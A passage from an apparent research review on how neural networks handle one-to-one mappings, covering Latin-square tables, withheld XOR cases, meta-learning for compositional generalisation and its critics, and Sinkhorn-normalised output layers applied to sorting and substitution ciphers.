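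Low accuracy was unavoidable on the random squares. For a typical blank, each of the 96 wrong outputs has a 0.7 chance of being absent from the visible cells in the blank's row, and the same chance of being absent from those in its column. Elimination therefore leaves about 0.7 × 0.7 × 96 + 1 ≈ 48 possible answers, and guessing among them gives an accuracy of about 2.1 per cent. Gu and colleagues also proved that, as the tables grow, no learner can maintain any fixed level of accuracy on random Latin squares, because too many squares fit the visible cells.

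The networks did much worse than a random guesser, which would be right 1 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that an output already used in the same row or column is always wrong, so reusing such outputs can push accuracy below chance. If the networks chose randomly among the 48 unused outputs whenever they avoided this error, only about 2 per cent of their predictions obeyed the one-to-one rule, compared with about half for a random guesser.

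A simple calculation shows how training can produce this tendency. The table is for addition modulo 5, with only 2 ∘ 3 blank, and the network has one weight from each row label and each column label to each output. The right answer for the blank cell is 0, but 0 is wrong for all four visible cells in row 2, like white in the example of letters and colours. With the same settings as in that example, the first step lowers the weight from row 2 to output 0 by 0.8 and raises the weight from row 2 to every other output by 0.2. The weights from column 3 change in the same way. After one step, the right answer has a score of −1.6 and every other output has 0.4, so the probability of the right answer falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

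This network is too simple to learn addition, so the calculation shows only the direction in which training begins. A larger network can overcome this effect on an addition table by adding angles, but there is no similar shortcut for a random Latin square.

Gu and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of table. Each of 64 symbols had one part that followed a group law and another that followed a smaller random Latin square. The complete table was always one-to-one in its rows and columns. With about 30 per cent of the cells in training, the median results were:

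| Symbols in the random part | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |
| 16 | 1.7% |
| 32 | 0.3% |
| 64 (no group part) | 0.07% |

Chance accuracy is 1.6 per cent. A random table of eight symbols has only 64 cells, each of which recurs 64 times in the complete table, so a network can memorise it. With 32 random symbols, the networks still identified the group part, which had two possible values, in 98 per cent of cells. Accuracy thus rose with the amount of regularity that the networks could reuse across the table, although the one-to-one rule held equally well in every case.

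A more direct test of elimination would leave one blank in each row of a random Latin square. A learner that used the one-to-one rule would fill in every blank correctly.

Networks also seem to miss some other simple rules. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for signs that networks trained on group tables treat the identity element e specially. Accuracy on cells with e closely followed accuracy on the rest of the table. When the researchers withheld every cell containing some element g, no network reliably answered g for g ∘ e. This is another novel-symbol problem, where symmetry already limits networks with one-hot inputs. The networks showed weak signs of having learned that a ∘ b = b ∘ a.

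Training on a single table does little to encourage a network to use elimination, but changing the table with every input can. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) assigned symbols to group elements afresh in every input, so the transformer had to infer the table from the examples in that input. Given 50 examples, it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions that could be solved by elimination within a row or column, and 60 per cent of those that could be solved from the examples by associativity. It also had some success with Latin squares that were not group tables, especially on the elimination questions.

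### Composing and comparing stored facts

Networks can also combine separate facts stored in their weights. For example, a network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 could infer when Barack's wife was born. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues studied this kind of composition alongside comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?* summarises their finding that, after prolonged training, transformers could make new comparisons even with facts they had never compared during training, but could make new compositions only from facts that had already appeared in other compositions.

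For a comparison, a transformer can look up both ages at the same time, but for composition it must find Michelle before it can look up her year of birth, so it needs the second fact in a later layer. If that fact appeared only by itself in training, the network may have stored it only in an earlier layer. The networks that composed lookup tables had a similar problem when one function could not use another function's code for a symbol.

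In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer whose layers share the same weights, so a stored fact is available at every depth. They taught it 40,000 invented facts and kept 2,000 of them out of all composed training questions. The network learned its training data in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right intermediate entity for composed questions involving the 2,000 facts. Its final answers to these questions became reliable after about a million steps. Composition can therefore extend to facts never composed in training, at least with shared weights.

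He and colleagues then taught the network 2,000 new facts without any composed questions about them. It could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a composition, but when the new fact belonged in the second step, it found the intermediate entity and not the answer. Even with shared weights, the network had not learned a way of composing that worked for every fact it knew.

The long training partly made up for a lack of data. When He and colleagues included composed questions that used each of the 2,000 original facts in both positions, the network generalised within 300,000 steps and found the intermediate entity in the same way. When they added questions only for the second position, accuracy still rose late, but the network did not find the intermediate entity and failed to compose new facts with old ones. Delayed success on a test can therefore come from different mechanisms,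 some of which generalise better than others.

*Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?* describes a task that does not require two steps. It divides items into eight sets, each with one item from each of six categories, such as animal, colour and number. If dog goes with red and red goes with five, then dog goes with five. A small language model learned to fill in such pairs for combinations of categories missing from its training, provided it had trained on enough others. In a smaller model trained from scratch, a simple classifier could identify an item's set from the internal activations. The model could therefore go from dog to the set and from the set to five, without looking up red. Although the categories match one-to-one, solving the task requires knowing which items belong together, not which outputs are still unused.

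### A withheld case of XOR

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested transformers on a missing case where similarity to known cases gives the wrong answer. The rule was XOR, or addition modulo 2. It outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so changing any single input changes the output.

The data were rows of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. In the next row, each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, so there are eight possible three-cell patterns. For each run, Gray chose one pattern and excluded the network's predictions for it from the training loss. Suppose the pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, and so does 000. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and several other similarity-based methods would fail to predict the withheld output. The one-to-one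 rule gives the right answer, because 110 gives 0 and changing the last digit must change the output.

A two-layer transformer predicted four rows one after another, using its predicted probabilities for each row as the input for the next. If it was wrong about 111, the mistake spread to other cells in later rows, and those cells did count towards the loss, so the network received indirect information about the withheld output. Gray used an algebraic solver to confirm that two rows contained enough information to determine that output.

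Gray counted a run as successful if accuracy on the withheld pattern reached 70 per cent. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all of them on two of the eight patterns. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes with each of the other six patterns withheld, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for each of four patterns, but only three of ten succeeded for one of the remaining patterns and four of ten for the other. The best networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, and Gray confirmed that two of them computed XOR.

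As in the operation tables, generalisation came late. Accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed close to zero until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85 per cent. Before that, the network made so many other mistakes that errors on the withheld pattern had little noticeable effect on later rows.

The networks also depended heavily on this indirect information in another experiment, in which Gray used a more complicated rule with 32 patterns and withheld eight of them. All ten runs succeeded when the network fed its probabilities into later steps, but only one did when it first rounded them to 0 or 1. None succeeded when the network predicted just one row, and its accuracy of 63.1 per cent was about the same as always choosing the more common output.

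The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only predict new cases from their similarity to old ones. But the networks that succeeded had a training signal that the letters-and-colours example lacks. In that example, no later prediction depends on E's colour, so a wrong answer for E never increases the training loss.

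## Training on many small mappings, 2019 to 2026

Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, rewards a network for working out pairs it has not seen. Instead of one fixed mapping, the network receives thousands of episodes, which are small tasks with their own random assignment of symbols. Its input contains some of an episode's pairs, and it has to answer queries that go beyond them. Here are three possible episodes with four made-up words and four colours:

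| Examples in the input | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| wif → red, lug → green, zup → yellow | dax | blue |
| dax → blue, lug → yellow, zup → green | wif | red |
| dax → green, wif → blue, zup → red | lug | yellow |

Storing "dax means blue" in the network's weights does not help, because the meaning of "dax" changes between episodes. If all 24 assignments are equally common, a network that ignores the examples does best by giving each colour a probability of 0.25, for a cross-entropy loss of log 4, or about 1.4. A guess that reuses one of the three taken colours is always wrong. Giving the unused colour a probability of 0.036, as ordinary training did with white in the letters-and-colours example, would produce a loss of about 3.3. A network that eliminates the taken colours can bring its loss close to 0.

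Episodes also remove two causes of the failure in Gandhi and Lake's experiment. Each colour is the right answer to about a quarter of the queries, so gradient descent does not keep lowering the score of any one colour. Training also updates the weights for "dax", because the word is new only within its own episode and occurs in the examples of others.

### Elimination with an external memory

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained networks on episodes that each matched four words one-to-one with four meanings. He used 19 of the 24 possible assignments for training and the other five for testing. Each episode gave the meanings of three words and had 20 queries, which were strings of two to six words that could include the fourth. The network had to infer the fourth word's meaning and translate each string in order.

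The network stored the examples in an external memory. One recurrent network turned each example's input into a vector called a key, and another turned its output into a vector called a value. For a query, the memory computed

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m) V,

where the rows of Q represent the words of the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and m is the length of each vector. A query word that resembles a stored key retrieves mostly the value beside it, which a third recurrent network then turns into a colour. No stored key belongs to the missing word, so the network has to find its colour from examples of other words.

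After 10,000 training episodes, Lake froze the weights and tested the network on the five new assignments. The network answered every query correctly in all five training runs. Three pairs determine the fourth, so no test episode had the same three examples as a training episode. The network therefore could not have succeeded by recalling whole episodes.

But the network could have produced this result without learning a general rule of elimination. Lake's episodes always had four colours with one missing, and each colour could be the missing one during training, so the network could have learned four separate responses, such as "blue if red, yellow and green are taken". Episodes with a fifth colour, or with two colours missing, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

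Lake also turned SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice", into episodes by shuffling which verb went with which action. He kept the original assignment out of training and used it for the test. The comparison network had no memory and learned the original commands in the ordinary way.

| SCAN test | Ordinary training | Training on episodes |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.03% | 99.95% |
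| The same, with 20 extra verbs and actions | 12.26% | 98.71% |
| "Around right" | 0% | 99.96% |
| Longer action sequences | 7.71% | 16.64% |

Part of this difference arises because training on episodes included "jump" in long commands, where it had other meanings, while ordinary training included it only by itself.

To encourage the network to use its memory, Lake had added a second objective, which was to reproduce the answers to the examples stored there. Without this objective, accuracy on "jump" fell to 5.43 per cent. With 20 extra verbs and actions, it made no difference, because there were too many possible assignments for the network to do the task without its memory. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* describes a related result by Kawata and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on varied data learned to retrieve information by its content, while those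 trained on less varied data learned a shortcut based on position that did not transfer to new data.

Lake acknowledged that his network did not meet Marcus's challenge to extend a function beyond the training space. It could assign a new meaning to a word only if both the word and the meaning had appeared in training.

### How people learn an artificial language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared a network with people on the colour-word language that Akyürek and Andreas had also used. Participants learned its seven made-up words from 14 examples. Four of the words each stood for a coloured circle, and the other three were functions:

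- "dax fep" repeats the colour of "dax" three times.
- "wif blicket dax" puts the colour of "dax" between two circles in the colour of "wif".
- "dax kiki lug" gives the colours in reverse order, with "lug" first.

One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, but in the test participants had to combine it with the functions. The 25 participants included in the analysis gave exactly the right sequence in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent of cases where the sequence was longer than any in the examples. Lake and Baroni excluded people who failed attention checks, as well as answers from stages that participants had not learned. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Lake and colleagues reported overall accuracy of 72.0 per cent with no exclusions.

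Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In 24.4 per cent of them, participants translated each word into exactly one circle, as if the functions were colour words too. Lake and Baroni call this a "one-to-one" bias, although two words could still share a colour, so it doesn't amount to assuming a bijection. In 23.3 per cent of the mistakes with the reversing function, participants kept the colours in the order of the words, which Lake and Baroni call iconic concatenation.

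Participants in this experiment could choose from six colours, although only four had names. Lake and Baroni had added the two spare colours to discourage reasoning by exclusion, so the experiment did not test it. Mutual exclusivity appeared more clearly in a second experiment, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without any examples. All but two people gave a different response to each instruction.

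### Human biases in the training episodes

Lake and Baroni used a method they called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) to train a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had four colour words and three random functions, and the transformer received all the examples and a query as one long input. A program assigned each colour word a different colour, so their mapping was one-to-one in every episode.

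To make the network behave like people, Lake and Baroni also trained it to make mistakes. They paired about 80 per cent of the training queries with the correct answer, to match the human success rate. For each of the others, the program chose between two methods with equal probability. It either translated the query word by word or applied the right functions, but with a 50 per cent chance of swapping the arguments of each two-argument function.

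For the experiment without examples, Lake and Baroni trained the network on the participants' own responses. Each time, the program picked one participant, put up to five of that person's responses in the input, used the rest as queries, and shuffled the words and colours. They then tested the network on participants whose responses they had left out of training.

| Response | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
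| Correct, with examples | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct on longer sequences | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistakes that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Mistakes with the reversing function that kept the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |
| Without examples: one circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Without examples: same order as the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Without examples: a different response to each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

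The figures with examples come from sampling the network's responses. When Lake and Baroni instead always took the network's most probable response, the best of ten training runs answered every query correctly. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none of the test queries right.

The close match in accuracy is weak evidence of human-like learning, because the training data contained mistakes at about the human rate. The small excess over 80 per cent is also unsurprising, since a function whose arguments may be swapped sometimes still gives the correct answer. For the same reason, word-by-word translations should make up somewhat more than half of the mistakes. They made up 56.3 per cent of the network's mistakes, which is much closer to the share expected from the training data than to the human figure of 24.4 per cent.

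Instructions that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the network (r = 0.788). This is better evidence because the recipe did not directly set the difficulty of each instruction, but it comes from only ten instructions.

Lake and Baroni also measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. On a logarithmic scale where higher is better, the network scored −358.1 on the task with examples, and a version trained only on correct answers scored −496.9. A hand-written symbolic program with the correct rules built in, which made the same kinds of mistakes, scored −357.2, so the network predicted the responses no better than the program on this task.

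Without examples, the network scored −693.1 and the program −1,008.5. The network had learned from the responses of 23 or 24 other participants, while the program used three fixed biases. So a network can learn human biases that are hard to write as rules, but it still got them from its training data.

The method also reduced errors on new words and word combinations in SCAN and COGS to below 1 per cent. It failed on every test item that needed longer action sequences in SCAN or new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning does not prepare a network for episodes outside its training distribution.

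### Familiar rules in similar commands

Two groups of critics tested the published networks more widely. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) first checked the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that 179 of them used a combination of functions that already occurred in training, if the names of words and colours are ignored. A network could therefore do well on these episodes by recognising a known combination and looking up the new names. The objection does not apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had kept that language out of training under every renaming.

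Woydt and colleagues then ran the network ten times on each query. In the worst episode, 41 per cent of its answers were correct. A function that doubled its input appeared once in the examples, in a command that also contained a tripling function. The network often treated the doubling function as the tripling one, although the examples gave enough information to tell them apart. Woydt and colleagues seem to have used the version trained to make human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected, but the 59 per cent error rate in this episode is far above the 20 per cent of training queries that had biased answers.

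Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this complication by testing the version trained only on correct answers. Lake and Baroni had reported that this version was perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new commands, and tried each command with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the commands correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

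One failure is easiest to follow with English words in place of the made-up ones. Suppose "blue" is the colour word that appeared only by itself in the examples. The command

red surround blue after blue thrice

should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this sequence in 46 per cent of cases. Goodale and Mascarenhas also allowed for another way of grouping the words, which raised the success rate to 70 per cent. At Lake's suggestion, they shuffled the order of the examples, and the two figures rose to 64 and 86 per cent. The order of the examples has no bearing on the right answer, so the improvement is itself a sign of unsystematic behaviour.

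Lake and Baroni had tested the network on a nearly identical command, with "blue" in place of "red", and it had succeeded. Either grouping of that command gives six blue circles, so the test could not show whether the network had put the colours in the right order.

Success also depended on which colour appeared only by itself. In the original order, the network got the command right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. A learner that treated the colours as arbitrary symbols would do equally well with both.

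### Rules slightly outside the training data

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested new functions that repeated a colour a set number of times. Every function in Lake and Baroni's training episodes had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn new functions that produced two to eight circles, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn functions that produced one circle or nine.

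The network's failure to produce nine circles could reflect a general difficulty with long outputs, because it had never had to produce that many. But it also failed when the command was to repeat a colour once, which requires only one circle, even when the same command and its answer were among the examples.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of functions. One mixture left out functions that produced four circles but kept those that produced three and five. The resulting network still could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. This result is the most damaging, because four lies well within the training range and the network could still have produced four circles by combining other words. When all lengths from two to eight were equally common, the network had trouble generalising at all.

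Lake and Baroni had reported that their best network could infer some functions absent from its training. The two findings are compatible if the network can learn new functions that resemble those it was trained on. They are not evidence of a general ability to infer how a function works from examples.

Goodale and Mascarenhas call the claim of human-like systematicity premature for three reasons. The network makes unsystematic mistakes even on familiar kinds of problem, it depends too closely on the details of its training episodes, and even good performance would not provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. They expect people to infer "four times" without difficulty, which is plausible but untested, because they did not try the new commands and functions on people.

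### A procedure that works for new assignments

Despite these failures, a network trained on episodes can do more than memorise them. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) worked out how a small transformer solved similar episodes. After training on 10,000 of them, it answered 98 per cent of 2,000 new ones correctly.

Suppose the input says that A is red, B is blue, C is green and D is pink, and that "C S D" gives pink, green. The function S therefore swaps two colours, and "A S B" should give blue, red. The network finds the answer in four steps:

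1. It labels A and B in the examples with their positions in the question, first and third.
2. It passes these labels to their colours, so red becomes "first" and blue "third".
3. It labels the colours in the example of S in the same way. Pink comes from the third position and green from the first.
4. It reads these labels in order, "third, first", and produces the colours with the same labels in the question, blue and red.

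Tang and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by disabling the attention heads involved, which destroyed the position information that later steps needed. The procedure works for any assignment of familiar colours to letters because it matches positions.

However, it would not solve elimination problems, because its last step copies a colour from the examples and the answer to such a problem is the colour missing from them. Lake's earlier network must have stored the four possible colours in its weights, which again limits what it could do with a fifth.

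*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to pictures on a 10 × 10 grid. In one episode, an object might rotate because of its shape, move right because of its colour, and grow because of a neighbouring object. The examples showed these changes individually and in pairs, and the network had to apply all three at once. The test used combinations of three changes that had never appeared in a training query.

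A network with 5.7 million weights solved 78 per cent of the test problems and averaged 87 per cent across four ways of dividing the data. General-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved less than 3 per cent. A specialised language model with eight billion weights also reached 78 per cent, but only after further training on the examples in the test episodes.

The small network relied heavily on examples that combined two changes. When Mondorf and colleagues removed those examples, its average fell to 21 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when they removed the single changes instead. The network had learned to extend combinations of two changes to three, but was much less able to build a combination of three from single changes.

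### A general disposition or one more task

Both sides agree that these networks get their biases from the training data, but they disagree about whether that matters. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that earlier networks failed because ordinary training gave them no incentive to generalise systematically and no practice at it. On this view, practice is a legitimate source of a general skill. People may acquire such a skill in a similar way, since children become better at learning words as they get older.

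Ordinary text could provide some of this practice, because a writer who introduces a new word often uses it again. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the practice explicit by giving a language model several sentences that use a new word and training it to produce another sentence that uses it. But Irie and Lake know of no network that has learned successfully from episodes that match a child's experience in content and quantity.

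Goodale and Mascarenhas regard MLC as training on a single large task. The network's weights do not change during the test, so it cannot learn a symbol outside its fixed vocabulary. They contrast it with model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. That method can add new symbols and train their weights. Irie and Lake prefer networks that learn from their input, because training then shapes the whole learning process and not only its starting point.

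The two sides also look for different evidence. Lake and Baroni compare people and networks on the same new episodes and count similar answers and mistakes as success. Woydt and colleagues accept some mistakes, provided the mistakes follow consistently from a wrong assumption. They want either broad tests outside the training distribution or an inspection of the network's internal representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect a successful network to handle new colours, word orders and functions, and want the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

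Researchers disagree less than they appear to about what the networks can do. Irie and Lake also say that a network trained on one kind of problem will probably not generalise to very different ones, and that researchers usually have to design the episodes by hand. The experiments suggest that networks learn a procedure that works across whatever varies between episodes, such as which word is assigned to which colour. The network may depend on anything the episodes keep constant, such as the range of output lengths.

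The one-to-one rule held in all of Lake's episodes, so his network had no training on when to apply it. People adjust their use of the rule to the situation. In an experiment by Lake and colleagues, people saw a new word when every available colour already had a name. Half of the responses reused a colour, and the other half gave the word a more complicated meaning, such as a sequence of circles. Lake and Baroni report that their network did not generalise to finer details of human biases that were missing from its training.

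A stronger test of a general disposition would train a network only on one-to-one assignments, then give it examples in which two words share a colour. If the network still excluded used colours as firmly as before, it would have learned a fixed response. Researchers could correct this by adding episodes with shared colours to the training, but they would then need a kind of episode not used in training to test whether the network had learned when to exclude used colours.

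## Building the one-to-one constraint into the network, 2018 to 2026

A designer who knows that a mapping is one-to-one can build that constraint into the output layer instead of relying on the network to learn it. In a table with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, softmax makes only the rows each add up to 1. Sinkhorn normalisation makes each row and each column add up to 1.

### Sinkhorn normalisation

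The method needs a square table of scores, one for each combination of input and output:

1. Replace every score with its exponential, so that all entries are positive.
2. Divide each entry by the sum of its row.
3. Divide each entry by the sum of its column. This disturbs the row sums, so return to step 2.

Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that this process leads to a table whose rows and columns all add up to 1. A permutation is the extreme case, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else.

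Suppose a network has learned that A goes with output 1 and B with output 2. It has never seen C, which belongs with output 3. Its softmax probabilities are:

| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The network prefers the used outputs for C, as networks usually do after ordinary training has lowered the scores of unused ones. The rows already add up to 1, but the columns add up to 1.39, 1.39 and 0.22. Dividing by these sums turns C's row into 0.29, 0.29 and 0.91, and dividing that row by its own sum gives 0.19, 0.19 and 0.61. A second round raises the last entry to 0.71 and a third to 0.74. The limit is:

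| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The constraint has filled in the missing pair, although the network has learned nothing new about C, but it has also lowered the probabilities of the two learned pairs from 0.98 to 0.87.

Sinkhorn normalisation also corrects the example with letters and colours, where ten steps of ordinary training had left white with a probability of only 0.036 given E. With the same weights, it raises this to 0.49 and gives each of the other colours 0.13. White's low bias has no effect because step 3 cancels anything that scales a whole column. The speaker rule from the word-learning experiments removed the bias in the same way, and amounts to one round of Sinkhorn normalisation.

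### Temperature, noise and the final choice

*Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a general output layer for permutations. The layer divides the scores by a temperature τ before normalising them. In the three-symbol example, C's probability of mapping to output 3 rises from 0.54 at τ = 2 to 0.77 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.5.

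Mena and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches 0, the table approaches the permutation with the highest total score, provided there are no ties. Finding this permutation is called the assignment problem. In the example, that permutation is the one whose three probabilities have the largest product. The correct permutation has a product of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.19, and the next best has 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.004.

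Standard algorithms solve the assignment problem exactly, but gradient descent can't train a network through them. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change the best permutation, so the gradient is 0. Mena and colleagues therefore used Sinkhorn normalisation during training and an exact algorithm at test time. The temperature has to be a compromise, because gradients vanish if it is too low and the table mixes many permutations if it is too high. *SPD* (2026), a method for putting lists of items in a better order, uses the same approach.

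To sample permutations, Mena and colleagues also added random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the scores, and called this version Gumbel-Sinkhorn. Each draw gives a slightly different table, so repeated draws can produce several permutations when those permutations have similar scores.

Mena and colleagues tested their network on sorting, which requires matching each number in a list with a position. After training on lists of numbers between 0 and 1, it made at least one mistake in only 1 per cent of lists of 120 numbers. An earlier recurrent network had made a mistake in 90 per cent of lists of 15. On lists of 100 numbers, Mena and colleagues' network made mistakes in 8 per cent of lists when the numbers were between 10 and 11, and in 99 per cent when they were between 100 and 101. Every answer was still a valid permutation, because the constraint guarantees one position per number,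 but the constraint cannot make up for uninformative scores.

### Training with the constraint

In these examples the network had finished training before anyone applied the constraint. Using it during training has a further advantage, because it makes the loss depend on the missing pair. If S(A, red) is the entry for A and red after normalisation, the loss for the letters and colours is

L = −log S(A, red) − log S(B, blue) − log S(C, green) − log S(D, yellow).

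E and white are absent from this sum, as they were with softmax. But red's column now has to add up to 1, so any probability that E gives to red leaves less for A and increases the loss. If each of the four trained pairs has a probability of at least 1 − ε, E can give each used colour at most ε, and therefore

S(E, white) ≥ 1 − 4ε.

If each trained pair has probability 0.99, white's probability is at least 0.96. In Gandhi and Lake's task, if each of the 90 trained pairs had probability 0.999, the probability on familiar objects, summed over the ten novel words, would be at most 0.09, so the ME score would be at least 0.991. These bounds follow from the arithmetic, whatever network produces the scores.

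Phillips had reached a similar solution in the 1990s by normalising a network's connections in both directions. Both methods require the designer to provide a place for every symbol in advance. E must have a row in the table during training, even though no training example gives E's colour.

### Two missing pairs

The one-to-one constraint doesn't determine how to match two remaining inputs with two unused outputs. Suppose the network has learned only that A goes with output 1, and its probabilities for the three outputs are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for A, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for both B and C. Repeatedly normalising the rows and columns treats identical rows alike and identical columns alike. In the limit, B and C each have a probability of 0.07 for output 1 and 0.46 for each unused output. Normalisation correctly shifts probability for B and C away from output 1, but leaves the two possible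 ways to complete the mapping equally likely.

Real networks rarely produce exact ties, because their random starting weights leave small differences between the scores. An exact assignment algorithm turns even a tiny difference into a definite answer. The algorithm ensures that B and C receive different outputs, which a high ME score alone does not. But for an arbitrary mapping with ten missing pairs, the expected number of correct answers is still one.

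*Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (Min and Gomes, 2026) examined how Gumbel-Sinkhorn handles inputs with more than one valid order. The networks sorted nine images of handwritten digits, and in half of the sequences one image was a blend of two digits, so two orders were valid. When training always used the same one of these orders, the network produced only that order. When training chose between them at random, a hundred samples from the network included both orders in 99.8 per cent of cases, in roughly equal proportions.

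An even split is right when nothing in the data favours either completion, but the method did worse when one order should have had more weight. Even when training used each order in proportion to its weight, the sampled proportions were off by 0.196 on average. Min and Gomes's alternative, which learns to move random starting tables towards different permutations, reduced the error to 0.063.

A single temperature causes another problem when some pairs are known and others are not. In *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision*, Eisenberg and Lindenbaum (2026) proved that in some tables no temperature can both make the clear assignments nearly certain and keep the doubtful ones open. They raised the temperature only for uncertain rows and columns. On puzzles with 49 pieces, this increased the correlation between the predicted and true orders from 0.20 to 0.29, although results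 varied widely between runs. They acknowledge that where the alternatives are symmetric, the network still needs other information to choose between them.

### Substitution ciphers

A substitution cipher offers such information, because the hidden text is in a real language. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) replaced the letters of English quotations using a random one-to-one mapping and trained transformers to recover the original from the enciphered text alone. They drew a new cipher for each training example from the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible ciphers.

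A standard transformer can decipher the same cipher letter differently in different places, because its internal vectors depend on context. Shen and Smith prevented this by averaging the vectors for all occurrences of a cipher letter before choosing its replacement. This guarantees that each cipher letter always gets the same replacement, but two cipher letters can still share one.

That happened with a sentence about Africa and Europe. The cipher had turned EUROPE into EMOZUE, and the network deciphered both M and Z as U, which gives EURUPE. The one-to-one rule excludes this answer but does not determine the right one. The sentence contains 16 different letters, so even with the other 15 correct, Z could still stand for any of 11 letters, and choosing O requires knowing the word "Europe".

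Shen and Smith built a second version with a bijective output layer. The layer produces a matrix of scores for the whole alphabet and applies Gumbel-Sinkhorn during training, with six rounds of normalisation and a temperature of 4.75. At test time it solves the assignment problem exactly. The table shows the average percentage of wrong characters, counting spaces and punctuation, which the cipher left unchanged.

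| Network | Texts under 128 characters | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier neural method on short texts | 7.68% | 0.00% |
| ALICE without the constraint | 1.09% | 0.06% |
| ALICE with the constraint | 1.27% | 0.06% |

The constraint did not improve accuracy, and on short texts the constrained version did slightly worse, by 0.18 points. That gap is larger than the uncertainty in either figure (0.07 and 0.08) but could still be due to chance. Shen and Smith suggest that a better temperature schedule might help. The constraint may not have helped because the text usually contains enough evidence to identify each letter without elimination. Forcing a permutation can also spread mistakes, because when one letter is given the wrong replacement, the letter that should have had it must take a different one.

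The bijective version shows the whole cipher directly, so researchers don't have to reconstruct it from the network's attention patterns. But it is slower, at about 140,000 letters a second compared with 1.2 million, because it solves an assignment problem for every text.

### Letter frequencies and words

To see how the network reaches its answers, Shen and Smith also decoded the internal vectors after each layer and compared the results with the original text. Single-letter frequencies were already close to correct in the early layers, while longer letter sequences became correct mainly in the later ones. In one example, the early layers produced strings of common letters, the middle layers turned some of them into words, and the last layers completed the sentence.

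This is roughly how people solve such puzzles. They might guess that the most common cipher letter stands for E, then look for short words that fit. The one-to-one rule excludes letters already in use, but letter frequencies and words provide most of the information.

Accuracy depends on the length of the text. Below about 30 characters, more than one cipher can produce sensible English, and the unconstrained network often made five or more mistakes. At about 75 characters, it made at most one mistake in over 90 per cent of texts. The score also ignores letters that do not occur in a text, which a network could work out only by elimination. ALICE's results are good evidence that a network can apply a new one-to-one mapping, but weak evidence about whether it can use elimination.

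### How many ciphers training needs

To find out when a network learns a general method, Shen and Smith trained ten copies of the unconstrained version on pools ranging from 10 to 10,000 ciphers. Every network saw the same number of training examples and was tested on ciphers from outside its pool.

All ten networks fitted their training data well, but only those trained on at least 1,500 ciphers were accurate on new ones. Training loss fell much faster in the networks that failed to generalise, which suggests that they had memorised the ciphers. In the networks trained on 750 or 1,000 ciphers, accuracy on new ciphers was high at first, then collapsed and only partly recovered. These networks seem to have started with a method that worked for any cipher, then moved towards one that worked better for their training ciphers.

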